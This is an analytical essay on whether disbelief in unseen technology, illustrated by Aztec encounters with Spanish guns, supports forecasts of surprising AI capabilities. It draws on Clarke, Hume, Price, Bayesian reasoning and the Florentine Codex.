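# Disbelief in Unfamiliar Technology Before It Is Seen, and What It Implies for Forecasting AI

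## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People have sometimes encountered a decisive technology that none of them had imagined, and have sometimes refused to believe a true description of one. Some writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) cite this pattern to argue that very capable AI may do things people now consider impossible. Their usual example is an Aztec soldier who has never encountered a gun. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) opens and closes its sixth chapter with this example. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI since 2001, and Nate Soares is its president.

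In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an Aztec warrior on the coast watches the first Spanish boats approach. They are bigger than any canoe he has seen. His comrades estimate how many fighters could fit aboard and expect to win. When he wonders whether the strangers might be more dangerous than their numbers suggest, a friend asks him to explain exactly how. He guesses that people with better boats may also have better bows, or perhaps even a long stick that kills whoever they point it at. A sceptic calls this fantasy and waits for the landing with his obsidian-bladed sword. Yudkowsky and Soares return to the story at the end of the chapter to point out that the boat carried guns even though the warrior could not have worked out in advance how guns work.

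The general claim is that what a group can imagine, or bring itself to believe, is a poor guide to what a better-equipped stranger can do. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and they expect such an AI to win any conflict by methods nobody had thought possible. They also claim that this is what "has usually happened" when groups with unequal technology meet. The word "usually" makes the historical claim much harder to support, because one real case would show that such surprises happen, but showing that they are usual requires a count of cases.

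Yudkowsky and Soares made up the conversation on the beach, so it does not count as even one case. This is easy to overlook, and Quirk's mostly favourable review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, lists the Aztecs as a real example alongside the book's hypothetical ones. The meeting of Aztecs and Spaniards was real, but the lucky guess and the scorn that greeted it are fiction. An author can always arrange for fictional sceptics to be wrong, and The Spectator's less friendly review, *The end is nigh*, remarks that those in the book's stories tend to scoff at a wiser, alarmed character shortly before dying horribly.

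### Three ways to be wrong about a gun

The soldier's surprise could be any of three failures, and they have little in common beyond the surprise.

Non-conception means that nobody in the group has thought of the technology, so nobody can assign it a probability. The group on the beach is in this state before anyone makes the guess. Disbelief begins when someone has described the technology and a listener, like the sceptic, judges the description false or impossible. Misjudged effect or date means that a person accepts that the technology is possible but badly misjudges how powerful it will be or when it will arrive. A warrior who believed in killing sticks might still think that they work only at ten paces, or that no enemy will own one for another generation.

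How far non-conception reaches depends on how specifically one describes the technology. The warriors on the beach knew bows, so they already had the idea of a weapon that kills from a distance, but not the idea of doing it with a tube, a ball and a powder that burns very fast. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar distinction between general and specific descriptions to defend their own speculations. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, they say that it is hard to predict the exact technology a superintelligence would use, but easier to predict that the technology would run close to the physical limits.

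Their sixth chapter describes all three failures without naming them separately. The sceptic's scorn is an example of disbelief. Their example of non-conception is a blacksmith of a thousand years ago who receives plans for a simple refrigerator. The device compresses air, cools it with running water and lets it expand again, and the air comes out colder than the water. The smith can build every part but will still be astonished by the result, because nobody in that age knows the law that links the pressure of a gas to its temperature. Their example of misjudged effect is someone in 1825 who measures the heat of burning gunpowder, compares it with the strongest explosives of the day and concludes that future explosives might be ten times as powerful. That estimate is correct as a lower bound but nearly worthless as a forecast of nuclear weapons.

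Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for another. If a historian proved that nobody in Mexico had thought of guns before the Spaniards came, that would not show how a soldier would have reacted to a description of one. He might have believed it at once. If a chronicle recorded a soldier laughing at such a description, that would be a case of disbelief. It would also rule out non-conception from then on, because the soldier would now have the idea and could give it at least a small probability. A commander who sends his men forward in a dense crowd against cannon may believe in cannon completely. His mistake is in the estimate, and more imagination about what could exist would not have corrected it.

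Disbelief and non-conception also have different remedies. A good witness or a demonstration can overcome disbelief, but neither is available for a thing nobody has thought of. Arguing that "they could not have imagined it, so you should believe what I describe" confuses the two, because the premise is about non-conception and the conclusion is about disbelief.

### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

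Sixty years earlier, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had sorted such mistakes differently in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), by whether the facts needed for a correct forecast were available when the expert made a wrong one. If they were, and the expert still rejected the conclusion they supported, Clarke called the error a failure of nerve. He thought this kind was more common.

His best example comes from a professor, A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. A body needs a speed of about seven miles a second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton could name, yields less than 1,500 calories a gram, so he concluded that it could not lift even itself off the planet. His arithmetic is right, but the fuel does not have to escape. It can burn close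 to the ground and pass its energy to something much lighter. The tenfold shortfall then means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine, plus whatever the rocket itself weighs. Kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had pointed out years before. A Soviet rocket reached the Moon in 1959.

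The second of Clarke's *Hazards of Prophecy* chapters (1962) describes a failure of imagination, in which an expert correctly understands all the available facts, but the vital fact is undiscovered and the expert does not allow that it might exist. Clarke considered this less blameworthy. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of stars and planets. The spectroscope, which is used to determine composition from light, proved him wrong, and Clarke does not think anyone in 1835 could have imagined it.

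Clarke's two categories group the cases differently from the three failures. His failure of nerve includes people who simply disbelieved, such as Bickerton, and people who accepted a technology but misjudged it. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, made an error of date when he told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket able to hit a chosen city was impossible "for many years". The astronomer Simon Newcomb moved from one failure to another. He first argued that no practical flying machine could be built from known materials and forces. According to Clarke, when Newcomb heard of the Wright brothers' success, he conceded that such machines might be marginally possible but said they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

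Failure of imagination covers non-conception. Clarke's purest example is the X-ray, since no prophet had suggested before Röntgen's discovery in 1895 that doctors might look inside a living body. It also covers some disbelief. Clarke imagines telling a physicist of about 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal, harmless apart, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal if someone brings them together suddenly. The physicist would call this magic and explain that energy has to come from a definite source, such as a chemical reaction or a coiled spring, and that no source then understood could supply a millionth of that amount. This reasoning would be competent, but the conclusion would be wrong because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

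The sceptic on the beach is much more like this physicist than like Bickerton. He is a disbeliever because he has heard the description and rejects it, but the facts that would have supported it were not available in Mexico. They were common knowledge in Spain, and Clarke's definition is a little loose because it leaves unclear who must have the facts. Newcomb is an awkward case for the same reason. Clarke accuses him of refusing to face facts but also says that he did not understand aerodynamics, and the facts were in other people's writings. A person can fix that kind of ignorance by asking the right people, but nobody could have fixed the physicist's.

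### Terms for weighing a surprise

A prior probability is how likely someone judges a claim to be before considering a new report or observation. Two warriors who hear the same messenger describe the same killing stick can reasonably differ in how much they believe the report, if one had thought such a weapon a one-in-a-million possibility and the other had thought it one in fifty. In a case of non-conception, the person has no prior at all, which differs from having a very low one.

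A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, or how often events of a given kind have happened. If, say, three out of two hundred rumours about irresistible foreign weapons had proved correct, the base rate would be 1.5%, a sensible prior for the next rumour. The difficulty is deciding which kind of claim a new one belongs to. Reports from a ruler's own envoys are presumably true more often than talk on a beach, and a story about a killing stick might belong to either group.

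Clarke's First Law, which he drew from such errors, is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. This is a claim about a base rate. Clarke supports it with a collection of errors, but he does not count the times a distinguished scientist called something impossible and was right. There must have been many, because Clarke himself dismisses perpetual motion as a wild dream, and the count would include every expert who turned away the inventor of a perpetual motion machine.

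A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, so that successive systems can be compared. A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the best score on a benchmark is 50 and has been rising by five points a year, the trend predicts 55 for next year. A score of 70 next year would mean four years of progress in one year.

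By that definition a surprise is not yet a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI research as yielding "jump after jump after jump" and list five:

- the image recogniser AlexNet in 2012
- AlphaGo's victory over the top human player of the board game Go in 2016
- the language model GPT-3 in 2020
- ChatGPT in 2022
- the first reasoning models in 2024

They give no earlier rate for any of them, so the list shows what impressed people but not how far each system was above its trend. The same is true of a more recent candidate. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that by March 2026 the AI company Anthropic "had stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. The phrase implies that Anthropic didn't expect the ability, but whether it amounted to one year of progress or five depends on how earlier models had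 scored.

### What would count against the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that people have sometimes rejected or overlooked something real. This is certainly true, and Bickerton alone is enough to establish it. A different kind of finding could refute each of the stronger forms.

If people readily believed good testimony about unfamiliar things, that would count against the claim that they generally reject such things until they see them. The beach story cannot test this claim because the sceptic hears only a guess from a man who knows no more than he does, whereas a fair test needs a witness. Even the Aztec example may count against the claim, since in the American Historical Association's *Moctezuma Learns of Strange Visitors*, men row out to the Spaniards so that their ruler will have true news of them.

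Successful foresight would count against the claim that non-conception is normal, and some of the best examples come from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. Their introduction cites heavier-than-air flight, nuclear weapons and manned rockets to the Moon, which people predicted for the right reasons, because the laws of physics seemed to allow them. Clarke cites an earlier example, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote of flying machines, carriages that needed no animals and ships that one man could steer. People can foresee a technology and still badly misjudge when it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, frustrated with a glider, told his brother that man would not fly for a thousand years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

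Yudkowsky also cites a successful prediction of his own. In 2006 he sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence works out how certain carefully chosen proteins fold, and when it appeared in print two years later, many readers called that step fantasy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are nowhere near superintelligent, have since predicted the folds of almost all biological proteins. This is a real case of disbelief followed by vindication, and the doubters had an academic paper on their side, but Yudkowsky chose the case himself and it vindicates him. He considers whether he was merely lucky, and answers that AlphaFold did far more than he had predicted. That is a fair answer for protein folding, but it does not provide a base rate. Estimating one would require all the comparable predictions from those years, including the ones that nobody now has a reason to mention.

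The last kind of contrary evidence is a good record among doubters. If most reports of astonishing new powers have been false, then the habit of disbelief that ruined the sceptic on the beach has usually served other people well, and his fate is no argument for dropping it. But we would need to measure how much harm the doubters' mistakes did as well as how often they were right, since a people could correctly dismiss ninety-nine false rumours and then lose a war because they dismissed a true one.

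## When doubt about the never-seen is reasonable

The sceptic on the beach heard only a guess. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about a fairer case, in which the speaker has seen the strange thing and the listener has not. John Locke told the standard story in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), in a chapter that John Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). A Dutch ambassador told the King of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he took him for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

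Locke names no source for the anecdote, so it has little value as a historical case of disbelief. It is still interesting because the king was wrong, yet it is hard to say what mistake he made, and Locke did not treat him as a fool. Locke thought belief in a report rests partly on how well it fits the listener's experience and partly on the quality of the witnesses: how many there are, how honest and skilled they are, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone contradicts them. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked on ice has both kinds of support. A man born in the tropics has only the witnesses, and Locke thought even the most trustworthy of them would hardly persuade him.

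### Contrary to experience, or only outside it

David Hume offered a theoretical basis for disbelief like the king's. In the chapter "Of Miracles" in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that we trust witnesses only because we have usually found them right. When a witness reports something that goes against everything else we have observed, we have to weigh our experience of witnesses being right against those other observations, and a wise person goes with the stronger evidence. Hume concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

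A listener in the tropics who followed this advice would never believe in ice. Hume addressed this difficulty in the 1750 edition, where he wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly". The prince needed very strong testimony because the reports concerned a state of nature he did not know. But Hume added that ice was not contrary to the prince's experience, only "not conformable to it". In a note, he explained that the people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be sure what happens to it there. Hume treated a dead man's return to life differently because nobody has observed one "in any age or country".

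Critics have called this distinction a dodge since George Campbell's reply of 1762, and Earman agrees with them. If "experience" means the experience of all mankind, the prince can learn of it only through testimony, which is what Hume wants to weigh against experience. Probably nobody had seen ice before people left the African heat, and on Hume's principles everyone then would have had a proof against it. Hume could appeal to the words "where all the circumstances are the same", but then somebody has to say which circumstances matter. No two days are alike in every respect, and the prince does not know that temperature is the difference that matters.

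These objections defeat the distinction as Hume used it, to put miracles beyond the reach of testimony, but a weaker version survives. Experience is contrary to a claim to the extent that it would probably have been different if the claim were true. The prince's years in a hot country would have been the same whether or not water freezes in severe cold, so they are no evidence against an ambassador who said that it does. If the ambassador had claimed that ponds in Siam freeze on warm afternoons, those years would have been excellent evidence against him, because somebody at court would have noticed. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and it also applies to weapons. A warrior's battles in Mexico would have gone the same way whether or not people across the ocean had guns, so his experience, however long, does not count against guns in Spain.

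He may still think guns very unlikely, because nothing he knows leads him to expect them. Hume made this point about ice too. Water does not thicken gradually as the weather cools, so a person who has felt only mild cold has no hint of what a hard frost will do. Earman replies that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as it cooled, and that either should have made ice a little less incredible. Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, adds that a person can have theoretical reasons to expect something he has never observed or heard of. A prince with a decent theory of heat could have expected water to solidify.

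Whether the prior for something never seen is zero matters more than how small it is. Earman reads Hume as holding that enough uniform experience makes a law of nature certain. Any exception would then have a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. Scientists do not reason this way. Physicists have watched enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still fund searches for it. Earman's reading may be unfair to Hume, who also wrote of weighing one "proof" against another, which would make no sense if every proof amounted to certainty.

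Thomas Bayes and Richard Price worked out a more cautious treatment of uniform experience. If an event has happened in all of *n* trials, and we start by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, the probability that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For someone who has seen only liquid water for 10,000 days, about 27 years, the probability that water will be liquid the next day is 10,001/10,002. The chance of an exception is about one in 10,000, but evidence can raise it.

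### Price's lottery

Price also attacked Hume's maxim directly. People believe a newspaper's report of which ticket won a large lottery, although a newspaper error is much more likely than that ticket winning was. If we had to reject every report of an event less likely than a false report, we could never believe a lottery result. Price also described a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man killed by lightning. If we rejected all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error, we would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right.

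Price concluded from such cases that whatever a witness reports is as probable as the testimony is reliable, as long as the witness is honest and the senses can judge the matter. Earman, who sides with Price against Hume, shows that this holds in some cases and fails badly in others.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness misreports the winner one time in ten, with no preference among the wrong numbers. She announces that number 79 has won. Her report is true if 79 won and she reported it correctly, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. It is false if another ticket won, she made an error, and she named 79 out of the 999 wrong numbers, which has a probability of 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. The report is therefore 90% likely to be true, and it would still be 90% likely with a million tickets.

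The same witness now sees a ball drawn from an urn that contains one white ball and 999 black ones. She mistakes the colour one time in ten, and she says that this ball was white. The chance of a true report of white is again 9 in 10,000, but the chance of a false one is 999 in 10,000, because every mistake about a black ball produces the report "white". Given her report, the chance that the ball was white is only about 1 in 112. She is as reliable as before and the event is as improbable, but the number of ways in which she can be wrong has changed.

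In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican corrects Hume's maxim. In his version, testimony cannot make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that specific event would be even less probable than the event itself. Millican credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, which people easily forget when a medical test for a rare disease comes back positive. But Hume overlooked how many different false reports a witness might have given.

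Whether a story about a gun resembles the lottery or the urn depends on how false stories arise. A liar who wants to impress his village can choose among hundreds of wonders, so he is unlikely to invent a hollow stick that makes thunder, smells foul and kills a deer at eighty paces. Such specific details make the story resemble the lottery. If a messenger says only that the strangers have a terrible weapon, his story is much closer to the urn, because fear pushes nearly every mistaken messenger towards the same report.

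Price understood that a witness's motives can produce the same effect. He said we would believe at once that ticket 1,500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate over ticket 1, though the two are equally likely, because someone who wanted to surprise us would choose ticket 1. Hume thought people enjoy astonishment so much that they accept an utterly absurd story more readily than a mildly unlikely one. He cited how eagerly the public accepted travellers' tales of sea monsters and strange men. If he was right, the general claim about disbelief is wrong for a large class of reports. But he offered only examples, and experiments on imagination and belief are better evidence.

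### How many witnesses a gun needs

Bayes' rule puts all this into one line. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes odds of 1 to 9,999:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a warrior gives a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to the claim that the strangers have a stick that kills at a distance. A messenger returns from the coast and says they do. There was a 90% chance he would say this if it were true and a 1% chance if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives odds of 90 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

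The warrior is right to disbelieve the messenger, even though the messenger is a good witness and is telling the truth. But he should remember the report, because it raised his estimate ninetyfold. A second, independent report of the same thing would raise it by another factor of 90, and a third would nearly convince him.

| What the warrior has heard or seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the gun |
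|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.01% |
| One messenger | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two independent messengers | 8,100 | 45% |
| Three independent messengers | 729,000 | 98.6% |
| Three messengers who may have copied one another | about 290 | 2.8% |
| Three messengers who all repeat one man's story | 90 | 0.9% |
| A demonstration | 1,000,000 | 99% |

Millican's repaired maxim gives the same answer with a simpler calculation. If each messenger has a 1% chance of giving a false report, the probability of two independent false reports is 1 in 10,000. This equals the prior probability of the gun, so after two messengers the odds are close to even. With a third messenger, three independent false reports would be a hundred times less likely than the gun.

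The result also depends heavily on the prior. A warrior who started at one in fifty would think the gun 65% likely after one messenger, while a warrior who started at one in a million would reach only 42% after three.

Hume's verdict on the prince looks better in this light than his critics allow, since he defended only the prince's refusal to believe the *first* reports. The King of Siam is harder to defend. On the warrior's figures, he could be about 99% confident that a single report was false, but he said that he was sure, and that the ambassador was lying, when the man might have been mistaken or repeating a tale. Price blamed the king's ignorance and thought that such a listener should find out how good the testimony was, which is sensible advice for anyone with something at stake. A ruler who gives the gun a probability of 0.9% can disbelieve in it and still send a man to look, because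 losing an army would be much worse than sending one traveller for nothing.

The result in the three-messenger case depends on the messengers being independent, meaning that once we fix whether the gun exists, hearing one messenger tells us nothing more about what the others will say. If all three got the story from the same fisherman, the second and third add nothing, and the warrior's estimate is back at 0.9%. Locke noted that English courts would accept an attested copy of a record but refuse a copy of a copy. He complained of people who thought that an old story grew stronger with each person who repeated it, and wrote that no such story can be more probable than its first source.

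Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose that each messenger would still report a real gun independently 90% of the time. If there is no gun, the first has a 1% chance of telling the false story, and if he does, the second and third each have a 50% chance of repeating it. The probability of three false reports is then 1% × 50% × 50%, or 1 in 400, instead of one in a million. The likelihood ratio falls from 729,000 to about 290, and the probability that the gun is real is 2.8%. This can happen without anyone lying more often than before, and the messengers may not know that they influenced one another.

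The mathematician Charles Babbage proved in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior probability above zero. Earman shows that the witnesses need not be good ones, as long as each is more likely to tell the story when it is true than when it is false. Excitable witnesses might report a gun 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there was none. Even so, 23 independent reports from such people would raise the warrior's probability that there was a gun from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 2.

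Despite this theorem, Earman remains unpersuaded by the many people who say that aliens have abducted them. Their drawings of their captors look alike, which he takes as a sign that they have watched the same television programmes. He says that pieces of a flying saucer would change his mind.

The warrior is right to ask for something other than another witness, because the messengers may all be repeating the same source. Suppose he thinks that, if there is no gun, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single rumour has reached the whole coast and that everyone will repeat it. Then, however many messengers arrive, the probability of hearing them all report a gun when there is none never drops below 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1,000, so a hundred messengers make the gun little more likely than ten do, and its probability cannot rise above about 9%.

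A demonstration avoids this limit because it does not depend on what anyone has heard. The doubter can choose the target himself, set it at a distance, check the animal for hidden wounds and ask for a second shot. If there were no gun, he would almost never see a chosen deer fall with a hole in it at the moment of the bang. If the chance of that is one in a million, seeing a single shot is stronger evidence than the reports of three independent messengers. That figure is an assumption, and the evidence would be weaker if a clever conjurer could fake the shot, since eyesight can be fooled. Price admitted that anyone who saw something incredible would at first doubt his own eyes, and would trust them only after he had seen it repeatedly and others had seen it too.

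A careful reasoner with a low prior and only one messenger will disbelieve a true report of a gun, and the same care keeps him from believing many false reports. The warrior in these calculations therefore need not be stupid or unimaginative, but he must have heard the gun described.

### Predicting an invention

Some philosophers have argued that non-conception is unavoidable. Karl Popper used the idea in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marxism, that claimed to foresee the course of history. Mises Wire summarizes his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences human history, we cannot predict by rational methods how our knowledge will grow, and therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

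The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper thought almost self-evident: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If we could work out now what scientists will discover in fifty years, it would no longer be a future discovery. *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

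Popper's argument is sound for the full content of a discovery, but forecasts seldom need that much detail. People can predict that a question will be answered without knowing the answer, as they do before a census. They can also foresee what a machine will do without knowing how to build it. Tsiolkovsky and Goddard expected rockets to leave the Earth decades before any engineer knew how to make one that could. Popper's argument doesn't count against their predictions, or against thinking a discovery 30% likely, since a person can take an idea seriously without knowing that it is true.

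Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes its rim, hub and spokes, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Predicting a radically new invention requires saying what it is, which MacIntyre holds already amounts to inventing it.

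This argument works for the wheel because the idea is most of the invention, though somebody still has to make an axle that turns freely without falling off. Most machines are far harder to invent than to describe. Roger Bacon described flying machines in the thirteenth century, but he did not invent the aeroplane. A forecaster can also describe an invention only by its effect, for example by predicting that within ten years one man will be able to move a load that now takes four.

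Another reason Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments don't settle much about the soldier facing a gun is that they concern knowledge nobody has yet. Spanish gunsmiths already knew what the people on the beach didn't, and a single traveller could have carried that knowledge across the ocean. The people on the beach hadn't conceived of guns because word hadn't reached them, not because thought has some necessary limit. The arguments fit better where nobody has the technology, as with the refrigerator before anyone understood gases.

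Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) relies on the historical record instead of logic. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals. This is safe only if the true theory is among those they consider, and Stanford argues that it often has not been. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from every part of a parent's body gathered in the reproductive cells and built the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because a common inherited material shaped them both, though this would have fitted his evidence equally well. Stanford finds the same pattern in later theorists of heredity, and infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

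The main objection is that past failures are a poor sample for judging present science. Far more people now search for alternative theories, with better instruments and stronger mathematics, and they may have found most of the serious ones. Stanford has answered that the reward system of modern science may make researchers more cautious about strange ideas, and so more likely to miss alternatives. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side has measured how often scientists miss alternatives.

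Stanford's argument is about explanations, but people also reason by elimination when they declare a machine impossible. Clarke's physicist of 1890, for example, rejected the exploding metal because he assumed he knew every source of energy.

### The possibility that is not on the list

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", and give it some probability even though it has no specific content. If the physicist had reserved a 2% probability for unknown sources of energy, he could have called the exploding metal very unlikely without calling it magic.

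Giving the catch-all a probability is easier than updating it on evidence. Suppose the people on the beach give 95% to the strangers winning by either numbers or better bows, and 5% to something else. Then they find ten men dead two hundred paces from the nearest stranger, with small deep wounds and no arrows. Numbers or bows would produce such a scene perhaps one time in 1,000. To apply Bayes' rule, they also need the probability of the scene given "something else", and nobody can work that out, because "something else" covers everything from guns to poisoned wells. If they guess 10%, the catch-all rises from 5% to 84%. If they guess 1%, it rises to about 34%, and if they guess 0.1%, it stays at 5%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that finding this number would require predicting the future course of science, which is Popper's problem again.

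The catch-all is still useful. It keeps the probabilities of the listed possibilities from adding up to 100%, and it gives people a reason to look for a new possibility when all the listed ones explain the evidence badly. AI forecasters who reserve some probability for developments they have not thought of face the same problem of a missing number.

The Good–Turing estimate is one principled way to choose how much probability to give the catch-all before any strange evidence comes in. The chance that the next item will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of items seen so far that are the only one of their kind. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

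Suppose a coastal town has captured 50 weapons from its enemies: 18 spears, 14 bows, 9 clubs, 6 slings, and 3 others, each the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next captured weapon will be of a kind the town has never seen is 3/50, or 6%.

The method treats each of the 50 weapons in turn as if it had been the last to arrive. A weapon would then have been a surprise only if none of the other 49 was of its kind, which is true of three. The next arrival should therefore be of a new kind about three times in fifty. Nobody has to imagine what the new weapon might be, so this is one of the few methods that work when no one has conceived of it at all.

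This method relies on a strong assumption, that the next item comes from the same source as the earlier ones and that the source does not change. The assumption is reasonable for words in a language or butterflies in a forest. It is doubtful for weapons, because people invent new ones, often by combining old ones, and a single discovery such as gunpowder can make many new kinds possible at once. It fails completely when a ship arrives from another continent. The 50 captured weapons came from neighbours, so they are no better guide to Spanish arms than the water of Sumatra is to a river in Muscovy.

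The estimate also depends on how one sorts the collection. If the town's armourer classes the three odd weapons as clubs, the estimate falls from 6% to zero, although the weapons are the same. An invention is by definition the first of its kind, so every item in a list of inventions appears exactly once. This gives an estimate of 100% that the next one will be new, which is true but useless. One could group inventions into broader classes, such as "new explosives" or "new engines", but the estimate would then depend mostly on the grouping.

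Even a correct estimate would measure only how often new kinds of weapon appear, not how powerful they are. A slightly different club would count the same as a cannon. The town could therefore lose the war to an unfamiliar weapon even if it were right that 94% of the weapons it meets next year will be familiar.

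## First encounters with guns

In 1519 envoys who had just heard a cannon fired described it to Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica (the people usually called Aztecs). His position was much like that of the warrior with his messenger, and in the surviving account he believes everything the envoys tell him.

### The report to Moctezuma

The account is in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, a history written in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, with a Spanish version beside it. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún ran the project, and his Nahua assistants wrote down what elders told them. World History Commons dates those conversations to about 1553–55, more than thirty years after the events.

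In Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 05*, the Spaniards put irons on the feet and necks of Moctezuma's envoys and fire a cannon, and the envoys faint one after another. In Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 07*, they tell Moctezuma that the gun sounded like thunder, that something like a ball came out in a shower of fire, and that the smoke stank. They say that a hill seemed to crumble when the Spaniards shot at it, and that a tree vanished as though someone had conjured it away. The Nahuatl word for the weapon, *tlequiquiztli*, means roughly "fire trumpet".

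Moctezuma nearly faints when he hears this. Many historians have blamed his cowardice for the defeat, but *As if His Heart Died* argues that the codex's descriptions of his fright refer to Nahua ideas about illness. Either way, he believed his envoys, since a story he thought false would hardly have frightened him so much.

The scene comes from the first, less reliable half of Book 12. In *Burying the White Gods*, Camilla Townsend (2003) discusses Lockhart's observation that the book reads like two documents. The first half, up to a Spanish massacre at a festival in 1520, is full of omens and reads like a fable, while the second half, on the fighting, reads like a military record. Townsend thinks this is because the old men interviewed in the 1550s had probably fought in the war when they were young but had not been in Moctezuma's council, and his closest advisers had died in the conquest.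 No indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s, and the only documents certainly written by an eyewitness during the war are Cortés's letters, which he wrote to justify himself to his king.

The best-known story about Mexican credulity is even less reliable. In it, the Mexica take Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. According to Townsend, the full story first appeared when Sahagún edited the codex in the 1560s, and there is no sign of it from before the conquest. The Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. The friar Motolinía wrote that the first villagers who met horsemen thought man and horse were one creature, but they corrected the mistake within days.

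Moctezuma's actions are better attested than his feelings. Every source agrees that he had the coast watched after his people sighted a Spanish ship in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as the Mexica called the horses. Messengers then came and went continually as the Spaniards marched inland. Townsend thinks Moctezuma tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the way. She also thinks he chose not to fight them in the open near his capital because he knew by then that they won such battles. These actions suggest that he took the reports seriously and kept checking them.

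### Learning to duck

The military half of Book 12 describes how the Mexica behaved under fire. During the siege of 1521, the Spaniards brought small warships called brigantines onto the lake around the capital, Tenochtitlan, each with a gun in its bow. They fired where the canoes were packed most closely and killed many people. Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 30* reports that once the Mexica had seen how the guns and crossbow bolts hit, they zigzagged instead of moving in straight lines. When they saw that a big gun was about to go off, everyone dropped to the ground, and the warriors ran in among the houses. Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 38* reports that the warriors moved sideways through the streets, and when a bolt hit someone, they crouched and looked for where it came from.

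They also tried to use Spanish weapons against the Spaniards. They used captured lances and made extra-long spears to bring down horses. They had captured crossbowmen shoot for them, or perhaps teach them, but the bolts missed. In Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 31*, retreating Spaniards leave a cannon on a round sacrificial stone, and the warriors drag it off and throw it into deep water. Without powder or training they couldn't have fired it, so they could only keep the Spaniards from getting it back.

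The Mexica could evidently tell an unfamiliar weapon that worked from one that didn't. When the Spaniards built a catapult, Cortés wrote that it terrified the enemy, although he admitted that it never worked. In the Nahua account that Townsend quotes, the stone fell almost straight down behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards stood around jabbing fingers in one another's faces.

### Tanegashima and Whitianga

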